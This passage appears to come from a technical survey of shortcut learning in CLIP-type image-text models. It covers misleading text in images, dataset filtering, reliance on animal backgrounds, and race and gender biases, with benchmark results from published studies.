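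Erasing part of a picture could lower the score even if the text didn't matter, because it removes other details and leaves smudges. As a control, the researchers erased areas that matched the outlines of text in other images, and the mean score fell only to 0.326. Erasing only the words that appeared in the caption lowered the mean to 0.299, compared with 0.334 for the matching control. Almost all of the loss therefore came from the words that the caption repeated.

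CLIP multiplies its similarity scores by 100, so a drop from 0.336 to 0.297 cuts the odds of the right caption against a rival by a factor of more than 40, if the rival's score stays the same. However, some images scored higher without their text, and that text could be an irrelevant watermark or a name on a bag.

### How filtering passes the preference on

This matters for later models because LAION's creators used CLIP to choose the data. For *LAION-5B* (2022), Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues collected about 50 billion images with alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model to score how well each image matched its text. They then discarded English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the images. The threshold for the earlier LAION-400M was 0.3, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024).

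Filtering image-caption pairs with OpenAI's CLIP creates a feedback loop. CLIP gives higher scores to images whose text matches the caption, so a pair with a weak visual match can pass the filter because of its text. The next model trains on the pairs that passed, where reading text in images is more useful than in the unfiltered collection. Someone can then use that model to filter another dataset.

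The erasing experiment supports only part of this account. With the text erased, the mean score is 0.297, still above the threshold of 0.28, so the average image with text would have passed without it. The experiment also covers only pairs that LAION kept, so it cannot show how common parrot captions were among the pairs LAION rejected.

For comparison, Lin and colleagues examined 9.2 million images from Conceptual 12M, a web collection built with fixed rules and no CLIP filter. Text appeared in 37.1% of the images, and the overlap rate was 6.2% by exact match and 16.8% by fuzzy match. These figures are lower than LAION's, as the feedback account predicts, but the two collections also differ in other ways. Parrot captions are therefore common on the web even before CLIP filtering.

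There is less evidence that each generation of models becomes more vulnerable. Lin and colleagues made images of single words on blank backgrounds and measured how similar each image was to its word. The mean similarity was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a model trained on LAION-2B, which they took as a sign of greater bias. But on the misleading handwritten notes in SCAM, LAION-2B models are more accurate than OpenAI's. With the same ViT-B/16 encoder, Westerhoff and colleagues measured 69.2% accuracy for LAION-2B and 39.7% for OpenAI. Lin's images test whether a model can read a word, but not whether it follows the word or the object when the two conflict.

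### Training on more or fewer parrot captions

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the captions by training new models on subsets of LAION-2B, each with 3 million image-caption pairs. Some were CLIP-type models with a ViT-B encoder, and others used BLIP, a design that can also answer questions about images after further training. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for the CLIP-type models and accuracy on two sets of questions for BLIP.

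| Training subset | ImageNet | Ordinary questions | Questions that require reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.4% |
| Images without text | 16.2% | 71.2% | 13.7% |
| Images with text | 5.2% | 68.9% | 19.1% |
| Images with text, overlap rate 0 | 13.2% | 71.1% | 14.0% |
| Images with text, overlap rate 30% or more | 2.9% | 67.4% | 19.3% |
| Images with text, overlap rate 100% | 1.3% | 66.2% | 18.5% |

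A model trained on images containing text did as well on ImageNet as one trained on random pairs when the captions shared no words with that text. When the captions repeated the text, ImageNet accuracy fell sharply, while performance on questions that require reading improved. Shorter captions may explain some of the drop, because captions with very high overlap rates also tend to be shorter and so offer less to learn from.

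The differences persisted with 12 million pairs. ImageNet accuracy was 31.4% with random pairs, 37.0% without text and 12.9% with text only.

CLIP scores were a poor guide to the value of these subsets. Pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.3 when the researchers erased the text from the images had a mean score of 0.376, but a model trained on them reached only 0.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose scores rose after erasing had a lower mean, 0.319, yet produced a model with 12.3% accuracy.

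### Removing or hiding text before training

In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple (2023) tested text removal at a much larger scale. They started from 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image, and trained ViT-B/16 models on four versions of the data, using the same batch size and number of steps for each. To test how the models handled misleading text, they added the name of a wrong class to each of ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images, choosing a class that OpenAI's CLIP tended to confuse with the right one.

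| Training data | Ordinary ImageNet | Misleading word added |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| 1.1 billion pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |

Removing images with text almost eliminated the effect of the misleading word and improved accuracy on ordinary images. The random sample shows that the protection did not come from training on less data. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, the gain on ordinary images shrank to 0.3 points, but accuracy under attack still rose from 41.5% to 74.6%.

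Blurring helped much less, possibly because text detectors miss some words. Blurring leaves those words readable, whereas filtering discards the whole image if the detector finds any text in it. Blurred images also keep captions that may no longer match anything visible.

Maini and colleagues thought that removing every image with text would waste useful pictures. Their method, T-MARS, covers the text in each image with the average color of the nearby pixels. It then calculates the CLIP score between the covered image and the original caption to check whether the rest of the picture matches the caption, and drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. Training uses the original, uncovered images from the remaining pairs.

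On 64 million LAION pairs, further filtering with T-MARS raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/32 model from 20.4% to 25.8%. Removing only images whose text matched the caption raised it to 23.1%, while keeping the half of the pairs with the highest ordinary CLIP scores lowered it slightly to 20.1%.

On the researchers' 500 hand-sorted pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption. But it also removed 50 of the 96 pairs in which both the text and the visible content matched, and 76 of the 234 in which the visible content matched and the image had no text.

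A separate experiment supports keeping the mixed images. It measured how accuracy changed when different types of pairs were added to a base set of 180,000. Images in which only the text matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as images with the wrong caption. Images with useful visible content raised accuracy by similar amounts whether or not they contained text. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it doesn't show how well a T-MARS model would resist a misleading label.

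In *The Devil is in the Details*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023) reduced the influence of text on the filter with less compute by calculating CLIP scores on mirrored images. OpenAI had not trained CLIP on flipped images, so the model is bad at reading mirrored text but can still recognize mirrored objects, such as dogs.

### Does filtering explain the differences between models?

SCAM can be used to test the feedback account on trained models. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models with the same ViT-B/16 encoder but different training sets. Accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% on images with handwritten notes, but all ten models scored at least 97% when the note was blank.

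The ten training sets also differ in size, and some of the models trained for much longer. But seven of the sets come from a single pool of 1.28 billion image-text pairs from the web, which *DataComp* (2023) introduced for comparing filters. The models trained on these seven sets each processed 1.28 billion examples, with repeats where the filtered set was smaller.

| Filter applied to the pool | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Handwritten notes |
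|---|---|---|---|
| Caption contains an ImageNet class name | 317 million | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Image resembles ImageNet images | 293 million | 57.2% | 91.0% |
| Basic rules on language, caption length and image size | 298 million | 51.6% | 90.1% |
| None | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 88.7% |
| Image resembles ImageNet images and CLIP score in top 30% | 140 million | 63.1% | 80.1% |
| LAION-2B's recipe | 130 million | 55.3% | 79.2% |
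| CLIP score in top 30% | 384 million | 57.8% | 71.2% |

The filter for resemblance to ImageNet and the filter for CLIP score alone produced models that are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the CLIP-filtered model scored about 20 points lower on the handwritten notes. Its training set was also the larger of the two, so neither a shortage of data nor ImageNet skill can explain the gap. All three filters that used CLIP scores produced models that did worse than the unfiltered one, and the other three produced models that did better.

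The choice of scoring model may matter too. LAION's recipe kept fewer pairs than the top-30% filter but did less damage. It scored pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, while the top-30% filter used the larger ViT-L/14, which is more easily misled (40.1% on the notes, against 60.8% for ViT-B/32). The same pattern appears among ViT-L/14 models trained on ten times as many examples, where the unfiltered pool gave 74.7%, LAION's recipe 74.9% and the top-30% filter 57.6%.

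Filtering by CLIP score therefore probably causes some of the vulnerability, but models can be vulnerable without it. The ViT-L/14 model trained on unfiltered data lost about 25 points because of the handwriting. OpenAI's original models, which are among the most vulnerable, were trained on data collected before CLIP existed. Models trained on MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of OpenAI's dataset, also did worse than the LAION models, at 58.7% and 60.8% with the ViT-B/16 encoder.

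Like the weakest models in SCAM, the unfiltered ViT-B/16 model might have done well partly because it had learned less about text. If so, some of the damage from CLIP filtering is a side effect of the model learning to read text sooner.

### Why some text should stay

Removing text from the training data, like using Dyslexify, may make the model worse at reading documents, signs and product labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using a separate program to recognize text. That works when the text and the picture can be interpreted separately, but it is less convenient for a chart or a road sign, where the meaning depends on both.

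Yu and colleagues found a similar problem with digits. They suspected that filtering had removed many images with numbers in them, so they added 1.6 million such images back. Accuracy on two digit-recognition tests rose from 12.2% to 30.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by about one point. They concluded that developers should balance images with text instead of simply removing them.

An image encoder can learn to represent text without parrot captions, because it can learn from images alone. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained a 2-billion-weight encoder on three versions of the MetaCLIP images without their captions, using the same number of training examples each time, then connected it to a language model to answer questions. On questions about text and charts, it scored 26.8% when trained on all the images, 33.2% when trained on only the half that contained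 text, and 40.4% when trained on only the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents. A CLIP model of the same size, trained on all the images with their captions, scored 36.1%. The study did not test misleading labels.

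## Animals photographed against unusual backgrounds

Developers can filter out images that contain text before training, but they can't do the same for backgrounds because nearly every photograph has one. Researchers agree that CLIP-type models learn to associate animals with their usual surroundings, such as polar bears with snow. They disagree about how much harm this does, mainly because photographs of an animal in different places usually differ in other ways too.

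### How far web pretraining helps

The evidence for pretraining comes largely from altered versions of ImageNet. In 2021, Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Both classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet test photos correctly. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, toys and sculptures of many of the same things, CLIP scored 88.9% and the ResNet 37.7%. On sketches, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ResNet 25.2%.

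*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness gain: the size of the training set, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss. Variety accounted for most of the gain, and the other four for little or none. For example, a CLIP-type model trained on ImageNet photos with their original web captions was about as fragile as an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

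A varied training set might help simply because it contains images much like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed the images closest to the test images from LAION until the rest were no more similar to them than ImageNet's training photos are, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches explain only part of CLIP's advantage.

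Most of these tests change the style of an image or use new photographs of the same things. Web data varies in those respects, but it may vary much less in where animals appear. For example, drawings of polar bears often include snow, just as photographs do.

### Birds pasted onto land and water

Waterbirds is a standard test of reliance on backgrounds. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, and the model has to say whether each is a water bird or a land bird. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, report these results for OpenAI's CLIP without any further training:

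| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Land birds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The four accuracies average 87.0%, but the lowest, called worst-group accuracy, is 70.1%, for water birds on land. Because the backgrounds are artificial, these birds should not differ systematically from water birds on water in pose or distance from the camera. The background is therefore the likely cause of the lower accuracy.

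Worst-group accuracy also reflects the model's general preference for one answer. The model classified land birds more accurately than water birds even on water backgrounds, so it leaned towards "land bird" whatever the scene. Changing the background lowered accuracy by 18.2 points for water birds and 8.6 for land birds, and these drops measure reliance on the background more directly than worst-group accuracy does. The class names may add to the problem, since "waterbird" contains "water" and might fit a picture of a lake with no bird in it.

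Ranasinghe and colleagues attribute the errors to CLIP's failure to locate objects accurately. When they compared each part of an image with the class names, CLIP tended to identify the main object everywhere, including in the background. They therefore trained a modified version, CLIPpy, which builds the image vector by taking the largest value of each component over all positions in the image. They suggest this concentrates each training update on the object's location.

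When the background changed from water to land, accuracy on water birds fell from 80.2% to 48.1% for the CLIPpy team's reproduction of CLIP, but only from 76.9% to 74.9% for CLIPpy. CLIPpy scored only about one point lower than the reproduction on ImageNet. CLIPpy's image encoder also started from weights that another method had trained on images alone, so the new way of combining positions may not explain all of the improvement.

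### Sorting wildlife photographs by background

Pasted birds look unnatural, and results from two classes of bird are weak evidence about animals in general. For CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues used real photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They searched for animals whose names are among ImageNet's 1,000 classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photos of each. They manually removed photos that showed the wrong animal, had damaged pixels, included more than one kind of animal, or showed an animal that was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They then labelled each background as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, sky or a human hand.

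In the last step, the researchers chose the test photos using a CLIP-type model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. The model classified each photo into one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers kept an animal only if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photos with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones.

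| Animal | Easy background | Hard background |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow, 97.6% | grass, 70.9% |
| Black swan | water, 93.6% | earth, 68.9% |
| Flamingo | water, 79.7% | sky, 55.5% |
| Vulture | sky, 87.8% | tree, 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | earth, 56.9% | hand, 17.0% |

The easy backgrounds are mostly places where one would expect to find the animal. However, the researchers sorted the photos by the model's accuracy, not by how often each background appears in LAION, so the link to the training data is only inferred from the model's behaviour. That inference is plausible for polar bears and snow.

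Choosing the best and worst backgrounds also exaggerates the difference. The hard groups contain an average of 132 photos, few enough for a 5-point difference in a single class to arise by chance. Chance can't explain the whole result, since accuracy over the full collection fell from 67.1% to 37.0% for the model used for the sorting. But that drop of 30.2 points is the largest among the 21 CLIP-type models in the study's main comparison. Accuracy for the other 20 fell by 9.4 to 24.2 points, which are better estimates of the difference.

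### More data, larger models and better filtering

The next table shows how accuracy changed from the easy group to the hard group for two sizes of image encoder. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web datasets with stricter filtering than LAION.

| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 73.1% → 52.2% | 80.9% → 63.3% |
| LAION-2B | 73.2% → 53.2% | 82.2% → 66.3% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 73.1% → 56.6% | 85.4% → 70.3% |
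| DataComp-1B | 80.4% → 64.2% | 89.3% → 79.9% |
| DFN-2B | 85.0% → 70.6% | 90.8% → 80.6% |

Training on five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for the smaller encoder and 1.6 for the larger. OpenAI's much smaller dataset did better than LAION-2B with both encoders. This would be expected if the additional images have the same backgrounds as the first ones.

Larger encoders generally had smaller drops. With LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG, the largest encoder tested, although ViT-G did slightly worse than the smaller ViT-H. Training on filtered datasets also reduced the drop. With ViT-L/14, it was 9.4 points for DataComp-1B, compared with 16.0 for LAION-2B.

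These improvements may reflect better animal recognition in general rather than less reliance on backgrounds, because errors fell by similar proportions on easy and hard photos. With ViT-L/14, moving from LAION-400M to DataComp-1B cut the error rate from 19.1% to 10.7% on easy photos and from 36.7% to 20.1% on hard ones. The error rate on hard photos remained about 1.9 times the rate on easy ones. Across all 21 models, this ratio ranges from 1.5 to 2.1 and does not fall as models improve.

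Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, a measure that compares models after adjusting for their accuracy on easy photos. Either way, larger models and models trained on better-filtered data give fewer wrong answers on photos with unusual backgrounds. It is less clear whether the shortcut itself has weakened.

DataComp-1B also has an advantage in this test because its makers filtered for images that resemble ImageNet's, and all 45 animals are ImageNet classes. But the same kind of filter can make other shortcuts worse. In the SCAM tests, it made a model easier to mislead with handwritten notes.

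The study also tested two early vision-language assistants, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on an easier version with 20 possible answers per animal. Their accuracy fell by only 8.3 and 10.0 points, but it had less room to fall because they identified only 48.0% and 40.1% of the animals in the easy group.

### Why the training objective does not prevent it

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that CLIP's training method offers no protection against background shortcuts. Their simplified world has two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and two kinds of background, $a=1$ and $a=-1$. The background matches the class with probability $p$. Each image and its caption come from the same pair of signals, one for the animal and one for the background:

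$$z_A\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_A^2),\qquad z_B\sim\mathcal N(\mu a,\sigma_B^2).$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the normal distribution, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how noisy the signals are, and $\mu$ is the strength of the background signal relative to the animal's. Both encoders are linear, so they only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Training minimizes a simplified version of CLIP's contrastive loss plus a penalty on large weights.

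The theorem assumes that the background almost always matches the class, that its signal is less noisy than the animal's, and that it is strong, with $\mu\ge(\sigma_A^2+2)/2$. Then, for images whose background conflicts with the class, the error rate is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows, where

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_A^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_A^2)^2\sigma_A^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_B^2}}$$

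and $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\kappa$. When $2\mu p$ exceeds $\sigma_A^2+2$, $\kappa$ is negative and the error rate passes one half.

Suppose $\sigma_A=1$, $\sigma_B=0.5$ and $\mu=2$, and $p$ is practically 1. Then $\kappa=-1/2.5=-0.4$, and the model gets at least 66% of the conflicting images wrong. The corresponding formula for images whose background agrees with the class gives an accuracy of at least 98%.

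To test the argument on a real model, the researchers made a dataset of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. They assigned each kind a colour, which was used as its background in 80% of the training images. They trained OpenAI's CLIP further on these images, using captions that named only the object in some runs and both the object and the colour in others. Neither version did noticeably better on new background colours than the same image encoder with an ordinary classifier on top.

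The theorem assumes that the background is a strong and highly reliable cue for the animal, but it doesn't show how many animals on the web meet that condition. It also doesn't imply that CLIP is worse than other methods, since an ordinary classifier would also benefit from using the same background.

### Are models trained on ImageNet more robust?

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models trained only on ImageNet and concluded that they were more robust to the background changes in CounterAnimal than CLIP-type models. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet fell from 85.0% to 75.0% accuracy, while the same encoder trained on LAION-400M fell from 73.1% to 52.2%.

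Part of that difference is general skill at the task. The ImageNet models had trained on labelled photos of exactly these 1,000 classes, whereas the CLIP-type models had only the names. It is fairer to compare models that do equally well on the easy photos:

| Web-trained model | Easy → hard | ImageNet-trained model | Easy → hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% → 53.2% | VGG-11 | 73.4% → 56.1% |
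| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% → 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% → 75.0% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% → 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% → 81.5% |

The ImageNet models still do better on the hard photos, by 1.6 to 4.7 points. But the researchers kept each animal and background because a CLIP-type model failed on them. Some of those failures are peculiar to web-trained models, so a model with different weaknesses will do better on these photos. The researchers acknowledge this bias, since they designed the test to expose CLIP's mistakes. The results are good evidence that CLIP-type models have weaknesses the ImageNet tests miss, but they can't reliably show which kind of model is more robust overall.

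The same objection applies in reverse to tests built around the mistakes of ImageNet models, on which CLIP looks strong. In *From What to How*, for example, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot CLIP with simple classifiers trained on the vectors from its image encoder. They tested whether each could tell real members of a class from images that only contained a misleading cue. Zero-shot CLIP was more robust to these cues, and larger versions did better. However, the cues included 50 that earlier researchers had identified as quirks of ImageNet, so the test favours a model that did not learn from ImageNet's labels.

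A neutral comparison would have to choose the backgrounds without consulting either kind of model, for example by where each species is rarely photographed.

### How much of the gap is due to the background?

Even among CLIP-type models, some of the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photos may come from differences in pose. For example, a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. Testing more models doesn't resolve this, because they all classify the same photos and a flying flamingo may be harder for all of them to recognize.

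In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the backgrounds to see how much of the gap would remain. They used a segmentation program to outline every object in a photo, then cut out each object, placed it on plain gray, and enlarged it to fill the image. They used CLIP's prediction for the cut-out where it gave the true class the highest probability.

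Using cut-outs chosen by the true class reduced the gap for CLIP with the ViT-L/14 encoder from 15.0 points to 8.5. The gap should have disappeared if backgrounds caused all of it. A real application could not choose cut-outs this way because it would not know the true class, but that matters little for this purpose. A method that chose them without using the true class left almost the same gap, 8.8 points.

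With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline along with the image, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence against the background explanation because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture. The outline marks where to focus, but the snow or grass can still affect the result.

The gray cut-outs therefore give the better estimate. By this estimate, the background and whatever else the cutting changed account for 6.5 of the 15 points. Enlarging the cut-out also makes distant animals bigger, so some of the improvement may come from size. The remaining 8.5 points suggest that the animals in the hard photos are harder to recognize in any setting.

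Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, estimate a much smaller role for backgrounds. Their method divides an image into groups of similar patches and prevents the encoder from using one group at a time. If the similarity between the image and the predicted class was $s$ and becomes $s_k$ without group $k$, the importance of that group is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}.$$

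They compared the resulting map with an outline of the animal to decide whether each wrong answer came mainly from the animal or from its surroundings. GPT-4o then judged whether the true and predicted classes looked alike.

On CounterAnimal, CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background was the main source of only 6.2% of the errors on easy photos and 7.3% of those on hard photos. Confusion between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, accounted for 60.4% of errors overall. The map also showed correct answers based on the wrong cues, including a water ouzel that CLIP identified from the surrounding water.

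These background errors occur in about 2.0% of all photos in the easy group and 3.4% in the hard group. The 1.4-point difference is only about a tenth of the gap between the groups, far less than the cut-out experiment suggests.

The two studies used different encoders and also measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues count an error as background-driven only if the surroundings contributed more than the animal. If a jaguar's shape narrows the choice to jaguar or cheetah, and the grass behind it tips the model towards cheetah, their method counts the error as confusion between similar animals, even though removing the grass might correct it. A tenth therefore probably understates the background's total effect, while the cut-out estimate may overstate it because it also includes the effect of size.

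### Changing one thing at a time

To separate these influences, Agarwal and colleagues built their own test, COVAR. They took 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives. An image-editing model placed the object from each photo in 20 types of setting, from beaches to kitchens, which produced 1,000 images per class and 33,000 in total. They then made 11 altered versions of each image: four at different scales, two from different viewpoints, and one each flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, shifted, cropped and rotated. With the unaltered images, the full set has 396,000.

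New backgrounds lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photos. Accuracy barely fell for some classes but dropped by more than 50 points for others. The average drop is probably larger than the effect of the background alone, because editing can also distort the object or make the picture look strange. Testing the model on photos edited to have ordinary backgrounds would show how much of the drop comes from the editing.

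The same model scored 52.2% on the images with new backgrounds, but 26.1% when the viewpoint changed too and 25.0% when the scale changed instead of the viewpoint. Horizontal flips and shifts made almost no difference.

Changes of scale and viewpoint lowered accuracy by similar amounts but led to different kinds of error. With new backgrounds alone, the background was the main source of 15.6% of wrong answers. That share rose to 33.9% when the scale also changed, but only to 16.8% when the viewpoint also changed. Scale probably made the larger difference because a small object provides less evidence, so the same background has more influence on the result. CounterAnimal contains few photos of small animals because it excludes those in which the animal does not fill most of the frame.

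COVAR also gives less support to the idea that larger models and cleaner data solve the problem. Among encoders trained on LAION-2B, moving from ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG slightly reduced total errors, but background-driven errors stayed at about 7% of all images. Agarwal and colleagues argue that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on backgrounds. Their results for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 mostly support this, by small margins. For ViT-B/32, however, the background accounted for 23.6% of errors with DataComp-1B and 14.0% with OpenAI's data.

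### Correcting for backgrounds without retraining

Fine-tuning a model to ignore a known cue requires labelled examples, so several groups have tried to correct CLIP without changing its weights. Most measure progress on Waterbirds, but their baselines differ widely. For uncorrected CLIP with the ViT-L/14 encoder, worst-group accuracy was 27.6% in one study, 44.6% in another and 83.6% in the cut-out study by Rubinstein and colleagues. Differences in class wording may explain much of this, since a small change in the model's tendency to predict "land bird" can greatly change worst-group accuracy. Each method can therefore be compared only with its own baseline.

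One approach is to name the background in the class description. If the descriptions of both birds end in "on land", a land background should raise both scores, and the difference between them should depend more on the bird. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, let CLIP estimate the background itself. For an image $x$, a class $y$ and possible backgrounds $z$, they calculate

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

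For example, suppose CLIP assigns a probability of 90% to land and 10% to water. If the probability of "waterbird" is 60% with land in the description and 70% with water, the combined probability is $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.7=0.61$.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column adds more specific settings, such as a forest.

| Encoder | No background | "On land" or "on water" | More specific settings |
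|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% (90.5%) | 16.1% (88.8%) | 35.7% (90.3%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% (87.3%) | 66.1% (89.8%) | 60.3% (78.6%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% (87.3%) | 16.1% (83.0%) | 41.1% (85.8%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% (90.6%) | 44.9% (86.4%) | 61.1% (87.7%) |

Specific settings helped the worst group with every encoder but lowered average accuracy, by almost 9 points for ViT-B/32. The simpler descriptions substantially helped only ViT-B/32 and made ViT-B/16 worse. An and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to wording.

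In another experiment, they altered ImageNet photos, for instance by turning them upside down or blurring them, and added a description of the change to each class name. A correct description raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, but a string of random characters in its place still raised it by 0.64, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't come from the description's meaning.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, instead remove the background from the image vector. They put the vectors of many images into a matrix $A$, with one row per image, and approximate it as

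$$A\approx ZY^{\top}.$$

Each of the 50 columns of $Y$ is a direction representing a concept, and $Z$ records how strongly each image expresses it. Many pairs of matrices would fit equally well, so the method chooses the one in which most entries of $Z$ are either large or close to zero, which makes the concepts easier to interpret. The researchers compare the concepts with text descriptions to find those related to backgrounds, then rebuild the image vectors without those concepts.

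With the ViT-B/32 encoder, rebuilding the vectors without the background concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding them from all 50 concepts gave 39.0% and 85.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from removing the background concepts.

On iWildCam, a collection of photos from automatic wildlife cameras, the same method raised accuracy from 6.2% to 18.8%. But accuracy averaged over species, which counts rare and common ones equally, rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. The gain must have come mostly from a few common classes, and the model remained useless for most of the animals.

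Both methods, and a related approach that corrects individual attention heads, require someone to know that the background is the problem. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to work without that knowledge. It tests many phrasings of the class descriptions on each image and keeps those with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores, on the theory that a shortcut pushes the scores of competing classes closer together.

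Averaged over five models, SAGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 44.9% and average accuracy from 84.1% to 88.9%. Two earlier methods that, unlike SAGE, use information about the cue reached 41.5% and 38.4% in the worst group. With SAGE, ViT-L/14 gained 20.2 points, but ALIGN, a similar model from Google, lost 3.0. The theory behind SAGE may not always hold, because a background that strongly favours the wrong class can also produce a large difference in scores.

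Cutting out the animal is the most direct correction, but a program has to select which object to keep. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the true class to select the cut-out, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.6% to 96.0% with ViT-L/14. When they instead selected the cut-out that gave the most confident predictions from a group of CLIP models, it rose only to 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, a test that swaps the backgrounds of ImageNet photos, this automatic method lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%.

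## Race and gender in zero-shot image classifiers

CLIP-type models associate people's apparent gender and skin color with jobs, crimes and everyday objects. A program can't cut these traits out of a photograph the way it can cut out the background behind an animal. Radford and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that CLIP had learned many social biases from unfiltered web images and text.

### OpenAI's tests of CLIP

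Some of these associations are visible in single neurons. OpenAI described one that linked the Middle East with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responded to Latin America, and one that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These neurons show that the network combines these concepts, but not how often this changes its answers.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) used a ViT-L/14 CLIP model to classify 10,000 photos from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. The possible labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human terms ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three terms related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

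| Group in FairFace | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black faces received non-human labels almost twice as often as faces of any other group, while white and Indian faces received crime labels most often. One possible reason is that captions rarely mention that a white person is white, so the correct label may have matched white faces only weakly and "criminal" could more easily score higher. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but the result shows that such rates depend on the competing labels as well as on how strongly the model links a group with crime.

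The effect of the label list was clearest for age. The model gave crime-related or non-human labels to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19, but the rate fell to 14.7% when the researchers added "child" to the options. For people in their thirties, it barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

The researchers also tested CLIP on photos of members of the US Congress, using a list of 300 occupations. The most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". But when the researchers included every label with a probability of at least 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a second list of labels, taken from commercial image-recognition services, CLIP attached "blonde" and "brown hair" more often to women and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men.

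### Wrong labels and unwanted associations

"Gorilla" is a wrong label for a person. "Blonde" may be a correct label for a congresswoman, but a photo archive is still poor if it describes women by their hair and men by their jobs. A portrait contains no evidence of whether or not the person in it is a "criminal".

An association can be accurate for a population and still mislead about an individual. Most nurses are women, so a model that links "nurse" with women has learned a real pattern. The association becomes a shortcut if it causes the model to fail to recognize a male nurse.

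Researchers can count a classifier's errors by comparing its labels with the correct ones. An association between a word and a group has no correct value, so they measure how much more strongly the model connects the word with one group than with another. Someone then has to decide whether the difference matters for a particular use.

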